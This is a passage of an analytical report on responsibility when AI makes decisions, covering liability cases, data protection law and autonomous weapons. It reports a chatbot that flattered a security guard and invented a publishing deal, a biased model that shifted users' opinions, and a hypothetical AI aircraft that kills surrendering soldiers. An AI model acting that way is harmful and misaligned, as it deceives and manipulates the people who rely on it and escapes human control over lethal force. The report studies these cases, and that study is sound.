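The operator was partly to blame. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and she could have braked. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they hoped to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both deserve some of the blame and owe the victim's family an explanation. It was unfair that so little of the blame fell on them. Whoever designed the operator's job should also have expected her attention to wander.

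An official who approves refusals is in a similar position. Her name is on the letter, but the roofer can't see who set her workload or chose the software. The oversight rules that Green criticises can create a crumple zone in this way.

*Don't blame me*, the 2026 drone experiment, examined how responsible such overseers feel. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. An alarm sounded when the drone got into trouble, and ten seconds later the video stopped. Participants then saw six actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

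Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The help improved performance only when it removed the choice. The single-action group made better and faster decisions, while people with two options did no better than people with six.

The number of options did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned to the developer. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its summary reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

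*Don't blame me* concludes that designers may remove bad options without weakening overseers' sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The last round makes this less reassuring, because participants with several options felt more responsible for the crash than the single-action group, although neither group could have prevented it. Simply having options to click may have made them feel this way. They had also made more mistakes earlier, which may have affected their answers.

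The experiment measured how responsible people felt, but feeling responsible is not evidence that someone deserves blame. An agency could make an official feel responsible by giving her a choice of three buttons that all lead to a refusal. Whether she is responsible depends on what she knew and what she could have changed.

### What the law can settle

Under strict liability, a court can order a company to pay for harm caused by its AI system without the victim having to prove that anyone there was at fault. This is often the fairest way to compensate people, because the company earns money from the system and can insure itself or spread the cost among its customers. It also allows victims to be compensated when there is a responsibility gap.

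In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether an airline was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund him. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

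The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, finding that it had failed to take reasonable care. The tribunal did not need to identify a careless employee or explain why the chatbot got the policy wrong. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to reject because the airline chose to let the chatbot speak to customers on its behalf.

Moffatt dealt directly with the company that used the software. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether the software's supplier can also be liable. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them, and that its screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer and did not make the decisions.

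In July 2024 the judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She distinguished such software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which takes no part in deciding whom to hire. This is close to the distinction between a surrogate and a tool, except that the legal agent is the company, not its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

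If the agent theory succeeds, suppliers will find it harder to pass all the responsibility to their customers. That would be useful where only the supplier can inspect the software. Employers can still be liable for discrimination when they delegate the screening.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

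The directive largely removes the excuse that Matthias gave manufacturers, at least for compensation. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child. Under the directive, the child's family could claim compensation from the manufacturer if the robot was defective, even though nobody taught it to gallop. In some countries, the manufacturer could still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

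The executive who missed his meeting would get no compensation under the directive, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. For the same reason, the roofer could not use it to recover his missing benefit. He would have to rely on his appeal and on any claims national law allows against a public body.

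Liability also cannot fully replace responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may treat compensation as a running cost, and that liability does not cover risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm. If the agency pays the roofer what it owes him but never finds out why the system ignored his physiotherapist, it may refuse the next claimant for the same reason.

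## Reasons to keep a decision human when a machine would be more accurate

Suppose the software company fixes the fault, and the system now makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Anyone who still wants an official to decide the roofer's claim must accept more wrong decisions. They would need a reason other than accuracy, such as what the state owes the roofer, what makes public power legitimate, or what making decisions does for the people who make them.

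### Judging the roofer on his own case

A predictive system assesses the roofer by comparing him with past claimants. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully deliver individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, also finds predictive algorithms incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority rests on facts about whole populations.

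A system called NarxCare searches a patient's medication purchases to predict whether someone asking for opioids might be addicted. The prediction can go wrong because the purchases can include painkillers for a pet, as *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out. A doctor can ask about them and accept the patient's explanation, which the system does not process.

But people generalise too. An official who thinks men with back injuries can usually manage desk work is also relying on past claimants, and on fewer of them than the system does. Developers can also supply facts the system lacks. Buijsman and colleagues, for example, suggest a second program that would highlight prescriptions from vets.

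Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too much on what is easy to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. This criticism applies more to a scoring formula than to a language model, which can read the physiotherapist's remark. They also argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle. This second argument is harder to test, but it is not a claim about error rates.

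Individual justice therefore rules out a surrogate that cannot take account of an unusual fact, but it permits a partner if the official is free to grant a claim because of a fact the score did not include.

### Reasons the roofer can question

The roofer may also want to argue with the decision. If the official says she relied on the agency doctor because he examined the roofer in person, the roofer can reply that the examination lasted ten minutes, and she may change her mind. A language model could have a similar conversation, but the reasons it gave might not be the ones that produced the refusal.

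Sometimes the roofer's complaint is about the rule itself. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Predicting how officials usually apply a rule does not answer that question. An official who keeps refusing people in obvious need may start to ask whether the rule should be followed, even if she has to apply it for now.

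But the roofer can question a decision made by a machine if he can reach a person who understands it, will listen to him and can reverse it. An AI surrogate could meet this requirement if the roofer could appeal quickly to such a person and keep his payments in the meantime, while a partnership would fail it if the official could not explain the result she had agreed to.

### Being judged by someone who shares one's vulnerability

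Susienka argues that people lose something when AI makes a grave decision about them, even if human experts would have decided the same way. Someone who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves to have that decision made by a person who appreciates what it means for their life. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". It is part of recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents.

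On this view, AI cannot offer recognition respect because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. The official does share that vulnerability, since she could injure her own back and need the same benefit. Susienka's argument is about people who already have duties to one another, such as a doctor and a patient or a judge and a defendant. An official plausibly has such a duty to the people whose claims she decides.

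Susienka argues that a court run by AI would deny recognition to everyone, in reply to the objection that it would treat people as equals by treating them all the same way. A more difficult objection is that many human decisions already lack recognition. An official with four minutes for each file hardly has time to think about what a refusal will do to someone. Susienka would want institutions to improve, and fears that turning to AI means giving up on that.

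She goes too far when she says we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If an operation succeeds for 95% of patients with injuries like the roofer's, he has a good reason to have it. Her better point is that he deserves a judgment about his own case rather than a report on people who resemble him in some respects.

If the agency keeps its officials so that every claimant receives recognition, some people will lose their homes because an official made a mistake the system would have avoided. The argument from recognition is most convincing when the decision is grave and the difference in accuracy is small. It also applies mainly to refusals, since few claimants would mind if nobody felt the gravity of the decision to grant their benefit.

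For grave refusals, then, the argument rules out surrogates. It also rules out some partners, because Susienka doubts that being able to override the machine is enough. Officials have psychological and institutional reasons to go along with the system, and an official who only reports its conclusion has not judged the claim. She would accept a partnership only if the official had considered the roofer's situation and was prepared to defend the decision as their own.

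### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds each possible justification for such a right inadequate and proposes a right to better decisions, by humans or machines. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* describes this alternative as a claim to be treated by a "well-calibrated instrument".

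Psyche uses student grades to show how a right of appeal to a human can make things worse. Suppose a system grades 1,000 students and gets 80 wrong. Wealthy parents appeal against 150 low grades, of which 20 are wrong and 130 are right. If the reviewers correct 15 of the wrong grades but also raise 26 of the right ones, errors rise from 80 to 91. The errors now also favour students whose parents appealed. Huq would have reviewers examine and improve the system's overall performance, which would also help students who never appeal.

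Statistical calibration would not be enough for this right. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it rates as 70% likely to qualify do qualify. But if 60% of all claimants qualify, a system that gave everyone a 60% chance would be perfectly calibrated and still useless for telling who qualifies and who doesn't. The roofer would also need a right to evidence of how often the system is wrong and whether it makes more mistakes about people like him.

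Huq's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a human decision always protects people better. It is less effective against Susienka, who accepts that the machine may be right. But she has to explain why a claimant who would rather have the more accurate decision should face a higher risk of error to receive recognition.

One answer is to let claimants choose. The agency could tell the roofer how often officials and the system are each wrong, and let him pick. He might prefer the official because he wants a hearing. But he would not have a real choice if the official took a year to decide and the system took a day.

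### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal version of a right to a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), it restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. France adopted a related rule in 1978, barring courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess someone's behaviour.

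Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so the agency could not avoid the article by having an official sign every refusal without reading it. They also interpret the article as a prohibition, which would protect the roofer even if he had never heard of it.

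In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores lenders use to decide whether to offer someone a loan. The ruling closed another possible loophole, in which a scoring company could say that it only supplies a number and leaves the decision to the lender. By the same reasoning, if a software company supplied a fitness-for-work score and the agency's officials nearly always followed it, Article 22 might cover the scoring too.

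Article 22 allows fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents, so people have no absolute right to a human decision. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The roofer's file contains a lot of health data, for which the rules are stricter, and the agency would need his explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

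People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If an organisation claims that its method is a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply refuse to explain.

Article 22 thus restricts surrogates, as well as systems that are called tools but whose output people follow almost automatically. It does not restrict genuine partnerships, because the person in them weighs the outcome.

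The EU has not amended Article 22, although the European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group Liberties warned that the changes could lead to heavier use of automated decisions in areas such as welfare. The EU's data protection bodies wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22.

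The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the changes to the GDPR as planned.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed the rule on 5 February 2026. It now permits significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve especially sensitive data such as health records.

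### Authorising and explaining public power

A benefits agency exercises public power, so citizens can ask who authorised the way it decides claims, even if its decisions are usually right. John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government organised around algorithms, and argues that good results do not make it legitimate if people cannot understand its procedures or take part in them. A similar objection applies to rule by experts. A council of economists might set better taxes than an elected parliament, but citizens would still have reason to object if they had no say and could not follow the council's reasoning.

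The philosopher Seth Lazar calls systems that institutions use to exercise power over people "automatic authorities". Ji observes that this power often operates before anyone makes a final decision. A system's designers may turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. If developers trained the benefits system to predict whether claimants later found jobs, they would replace the legal test with one that no parliament had approved.

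Lazar argues that governments owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people their decisions affect. Citizens need to know how officials use power in their name to judge whether that use is legitimate and keep it within limits. A private letter to the roofer would not be enough, so the agency would also have to publish what the system predicts, why the agency chose that target and how it balances wrongful refusals against wrongful awards.

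Defenders of automation can reply that parliament could authorise the system and that officials' own habits are often obscure. An auditor can rerun software with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official's decision. This is a good reply if the agency gives auditors access and someone can turn their findings into reasons that citizens understand.

Susienka, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, also warns that citizens in a democracy may lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for society if AI infers their interests from data and acts for them. This warning is plausible for voting or making laws, but less persuasive for routine benefit claims, which most citizens have never helped decide.

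An AI can be legitimate as either a surrogate or a partner, but only if someone with the authority to do so has approved its rules and someone can explain them. A partner that nobody understands may be more misleading than an equally opaque surrogate, because an official's signature suggests that she could justify the decision.

### What happens to the person who decides

Buijsman and colleagues consider the autonomy of people who use AI to help them decide. They focus on autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine or finance. A person can lose this kind of autonomy while remaining autonomous in the rest of her life. It requires both skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgments in that field) and values that are authentically her own.

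Competence includes knowing when to doubt one's tools. A radiologist can see when a patient didn't hold their breath during a scan and knows the image will be unreliable. An AI system often gives no comparable warning when a case is unlike those in its training data. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding such warnings. They also worry that people will gradually lose their skills, which is one way human oversight can fail.

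Changes in values may be harder to notice. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. They were more likely than a control group to express the model's view, both in their writing and when the researchers later asked for their opinions. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and only 30% when it did not.

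A system trained on decisions from an unusually strict period might make an official who uses it stricter without her realising it. Buijsman and colleagues think a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deeper commitments. They suggest that small shifts could build up over years, but the experiments they cite are too short to show this.

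They propose giving people and machines independent tasks instead of having people correct a machine's work. They describe a breast-screening trial that replaced one of the usual two radiologists with AI. The remaining radiologist and the AI assessed each scan separately, and the patient had further tests if either assessment suggested cancer. This detected more cancers and saved labour, and the radiologist kept practising her full skill.

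This counts against partners more directly than against surrogates, because a partner's suggestions can shape an official's judgment every day. The screening arrangement was not a partnership as this report defines it, since neither assessor adjusted to the other. But a surrogate that decided every claim would leave the official no chance to practise her skill. Some remedies for weak oversight, such as giving her some claims to decide alone, would also help with this problem.

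An official's autonomy is a weak reason to accept more mistakes in decisions about other people. If a robot would save more of her patients, a surgeon could not insist on operating by hand just because she found it fulfilling. Buijsman and colleagues themselves accept that a programmer may reasonably lose some ability to code alone if she can achieve more with AI. The loss matters more when claimants depend on the official's independent judgment, as in an appeal, or when the decision is about the official's own life.

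### Hard choices

Some decisions about one's own life may have no right answer for a machine to find. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to such decisions. For example, a woman must choose between working as an accountant, which would give her more financial security, and as a musician, which would give her more artistic pleasure. After careful thought, she finds that neither job is better overall.

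Even if neither the accounting job nor being a musician is better, the two need not be equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But if the accounting job paid another $500 a year, it might still not be better than being a musician. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. A hard choice is a choice between options on a par.

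More information would not settle a hard choice, but Chang does not think the woman should toss a coin. She can instead commit to one option, for instance by becoming someone who puts music before security. That commitment gives her a new reason to choose music. Kozlovski compares people making ordinary choices to detectives looking for the best answer, and people making hard choices to authors of their own lives. An AI system could easily recommend one of the jobs, but if she simply obeyed it, she would give up the chance to decide what kind of person to be.

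On this account, high stakes do not make a choice unsuitable for a machine, since people already let software trade shares and drive cars. A personal choice is not necessarily unsuitable either, because if one job really were best for someone, it would be absurd to ignore a machine that could identify it.

Some philosophers dispute Chang's view and think that apparent parity is only vagueness about what "better" means, or ignorance of which option is better. If it is ignorance, a well-informed machine might find the answer. Parity is also common in small matters, such as a choice between two good restaurants, where people lose little by letting an agent choose.

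The agency may face a hard choice in Chang's sense when it decides how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award. The roofer's own claim is not a hard choice if the law and the evidence determine what he should get. Kozlovski gives a similar example, in which a society must decide whether to put the worst-off first or those who would benefit most. A machine can calculate the consequences of each policy, but a society that lets the machine choose has not committed itself to either one.

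Hard choices therefore give people a reason not to use a surrogate for decisions that shape their lives. A partner can still describe the options, check whether one is better after all, and leave the commitment to the person. But even a partner can do harm. Ji describes a security guard in China who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who never came. It had invented the whole arrangement. Ji distinguishes "opting" for a future, which means confronting it as one's own choice, from drifting into one. If a chatbot makes one future look certain, a person can drift into it while believing he chose it.

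### Delegating as an exercise of autonomy

Letting a machine decide can itself be an autonomous choice, much as Sarah kept her autonomy when she left the shopping to John. One objection is that Sarah may have had to ask for help because she had no time to shop. Prunkl replies that people already depend on electricity and on one another, and that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence. She judges dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible.

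This reply works well for shopping and could even apply to some hard choices. A man who finds two towns equally attractive might let an agent pick one and then commit to building a life there. But if he let agents choose his town, his job and his friends, and never asked whether he wanted the life they had arranged, his original consent would have little connection with how he was living. Delegation preserves autonomy better when a person can review it and take the decision back. The reply also doesn't justify automating the decision on the roofer's claim, because he never delegated it.

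Relational accounts of autonomy question the idea of a person who decides alone. On these accounts, people form their values and learn to make choices through relationships, which can support or damage their autonomy. *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy* (Kempt, Colombo and Nagel, 2024) argues that machines can become part of the network of relationships that supports autonomy. It illustrates decision-making with a woman choosing health insurance. She assigns a value to each outcome, then averages the values using her estimate that she has a 20% chance of health problems.

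| Insurance | With health problems | Without health problems | Average value | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Basic | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Going without insurance has the highest average value for her, but the basic plan has the best worst-case result. Which she should choose depends on how cautious she ought to be, and a machine could not determine that. It might correct her estimate of the risk, but this would change which option had the highest average only if her chance of health problems were above about 54%.

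A machine could still help her think about that question. Suppose her husband controls the family's money and has always told her that insurance is a waste. Kempt and colleagues think a machine that prompts reflection can increase a person's autonomy when the people around her are oppressive. Her autonomy depends partly on her relationships, so advice from outside them may help her recognise which preferences she would keep if she were freer.

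This relational view supports partners of that kind and allows surrogates for tasks that leave a person's relationships intact. But Kempt and colleagues add that people should not automate the relationships themselves. For example, a son could let an agent book his train to visit his sick mother. If he also let it write his letters to her, she would hear less from him, even if she got more letters.

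## Decisions to use lethal force

A mistaken killing is irreversible, unlike a wrongful refusal, which the roofer can appeal. Governments and philosophers have argued about delegating decisions to weapons for longer than they have about most other uses of AI.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun on many warships can track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, and Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects enemy radar, then dives into the radar. These weapons are surrogates for the commander because a person decides when and where to use them, but not which missile or radar they hit.

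A target-recommending system proposes a building or person to attack, and a human decides whether to go ahead. The system is a tool if the human forms her own judgment about the target. A remotely piloted drone may fly itself for hours without being an autonomous weapon, because its pilot picks the target and fires.

### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

Matthias argues that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for a harm. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, adds the moral premise that it is wrong to fight a war by means that leave no one to answer for the deaths. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal.

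Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon might attack the wrong people, or if it had learned to act in ways they could not predict. The commander ordered the mission, but she did not choose the target if the weapon really chooses its own. Blaming the machine makes no sense to Sparrow because it cannot suffer punishment. He concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, and compares it to using child soldiers, who are neither fully under their commanders' control nor fully responsible for what they do.

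One reply is that commanders are already responsible for weapons they do not fully control. An officer who shells a position beside a village knows that some shells will miss, and she is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow answers that the comparison weakens as the machine becomes more autonomous.

But then Sparrow's argument applies only when a carefully tested weapon commits an atrocity nobody had reason to expect. In other cases, as with the benefits system, whoever uses the weapon can deserve blame for errors that tests predicted or for skipping the tests. Wars already include deaths for which nobody is to blame, as when a well-maintained missile veers off course, and few people conclude that using missiles is always wrong. Sparrow could reply that the aircraft in his example selected its victims, while the missile failed. That difference would matter if a machine acted on reasons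 of its own, but no current weapon is known to do so.

The legal problem is more pressing. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, so a court might acquit a commander who was careless about what an autonomous weapon would do, even if she deserved blame. States could reduce this problem by making reckless use of these weapons a crime and by requiring that someone who understands the weapon be responsible for its use, a condition Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing.

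### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, objects even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. He compares killing in war with a criminal trial, which requires people to weigh the evidence and interpret the law, not just a correct verdict. Similarly, he argues, a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has judged that it is justified, and a weapon does not make that judgment by matching sensor data to a description of a target.

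In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for states to suspend work on autonomous weapons. He thought that something that cannot die or understand what death means should not have the power to decide who lives. In later work he based this objection on dignity, arguing that an algorithm reduces the person it targets to a set of data points and leaves them nobody to ask for mercy.

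Critics reply that people killed in war rarely receive the dignity Heyns describes. A gunner twenty kilometres away never sees the people her shells kill, and a soldier who shoots out of hatred shows his victim no respect. Someone under attack may also care more about surviving than about what his attacker understands.

Asaro can answer that somebody at least judged the gunner's target worth attacking and could have called off the attack. That difference may be small if a commander has sent an autonomous weapon against a single isolated tank column, but it is much larger if she has released it over a town to look for men who resemble fighters.

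Following the dignity argument can also mean accepting more civilian deaths. If soldiers would kill twenty civilians in an operation and an autonomous weapon would kill five, insisting on soldiers means fifteen more deaths. A defender might reply that armies with cheap autonomous weapons would attack more often, so total civilian deaths could still rise. This is plausible, but it is an argument about consequences, and Asaro's objection was supposed to hold regardless of them. Dignity is a better reason for banning autonomous weapons that target people than for banning those that shoot down missiles, where no person is the target.

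### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants and fewer than half agreed that they should treat them with dignity and respect. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can wait because losing it costs only money. A robot also will not take revenge for a dead friend.

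Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It checks each proposal against rules drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if any rule forbids it or no order requires it. Otherwise it looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians. Arkin does not say that existing robots are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they can outperform soldiers.

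The rules are hard for a machine to apply because they use concepts a sensor cannot detect directly. A camera can recognise a rifle, but a farmer guarding goats may carry one. The law also protects a wounded fighter who can no longer resist, even if his rifle is still beside him. Attackers must also not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. AI has become much better at recognising objects since 2010, but nobody has a set of correct answers from which a machine could learn what "excessive" means.

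A soldier can also refuse an order to shoot prisoners. Arkin wants robots to be able to refuse too, but a government planning a massacre could rewrite the robots' rules, which is easier than persuading thousands of soldiers to take part.

Even if the governor worked, it would not justify removing the human, because an army could fit one to a weapon that a person fires. Suppose a soldier would stop 70 of every 100 unlawful attacks and the governor would stop 80. If their mistakes were independent and either could veto an attack, only 6 would go ahead, compared with 20 under the governor alone. The benefit would shrink if the soldier relied on the governor and stopped checking, and two vetoes would also block more lawful attacks. The better arguments for leaving the soldier out are military, because she can't approve a target if the enemy has jammed her radio link or if a missile will arrive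 in four seconds.

### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Requiring a person to approve every target may add little protection. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the software was wrong about 10% of the time. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

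If the officers' account is accurate and the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The officers' check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male teacher who had inherited a militant's phone. Automation bias would make such errors harder to catch.

People authorised the strikes and other people carried them out, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But Asaro's objection still applies if nobody formed a judgment about whether the teacher was a fighter. Sparrow's applies less directly, since an officer who could have refused to sign bears some responsibility, as do the commanders who set the pace. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would let an army comply by adding someone to click "approve". To prevent this, the treaty would have to require that the approver have independent evidence, enough time to consider it and the authority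 to refuse.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense set its policy on autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

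The directive does not say what level of human judgment is appropriate. American diplomats told the UN in 2018 that this depends on the weapon, the setting and even the particular function. A commander might exercise enough judgment by sending a weapon to spend an hour searching ten square kilometres of empty desert for tanks, but not by giving it the same instruction in a city. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard for anyone outside the department to show that a given level was too low.

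Other parts of the 2023 directive are more definite:

- Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them.

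Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack do not need this senior approval, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

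*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Since the convention works by consensus, a few countries can block what most others want. According to JURIST, the United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Supporters of a treaty, led by a group of seven that included Austria, Brazil and Mexico, replied that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind.

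Russia is right that the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But the law does not specify how much a person must know or decide before a machine attacks, and most of the moral arguments are about that question.

Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the final text says "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement and said the next stage should be to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the agreement "watered-down" and warned that armies are already using the technology. Some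 observers told Farge that states should consider a separate process outside the convention. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the argument in 2026 was about whether an AI company may set its own limits. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept his terms, and it refused on 26 February.

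In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. He said they might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough and that adequate safeguards do not exist. His position is closer to Arkin's moratorium than to Asaro's ban, since a better model could resolve his objection. He said that Anthropic had offered to help make such systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

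Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to do this, DW reported. But "human involvement" could mean no more than a commander activating the weapon. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous". The phrase "any lawful use" would also cover any autonomous weapon that the Pentagon had approved under its own directive.

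In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the department ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change Claude's safeguards. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

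The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight, and that a model that refused a task mid-operation could lead to deaths. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and described his two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. A limit that both sides know in advance is less dangerous than an unexpected refusal, because planners can choose other equipment. The Pentagon's argument would justify buying from another supplier, but calling Amodei's company a security risk is a much harsher step.

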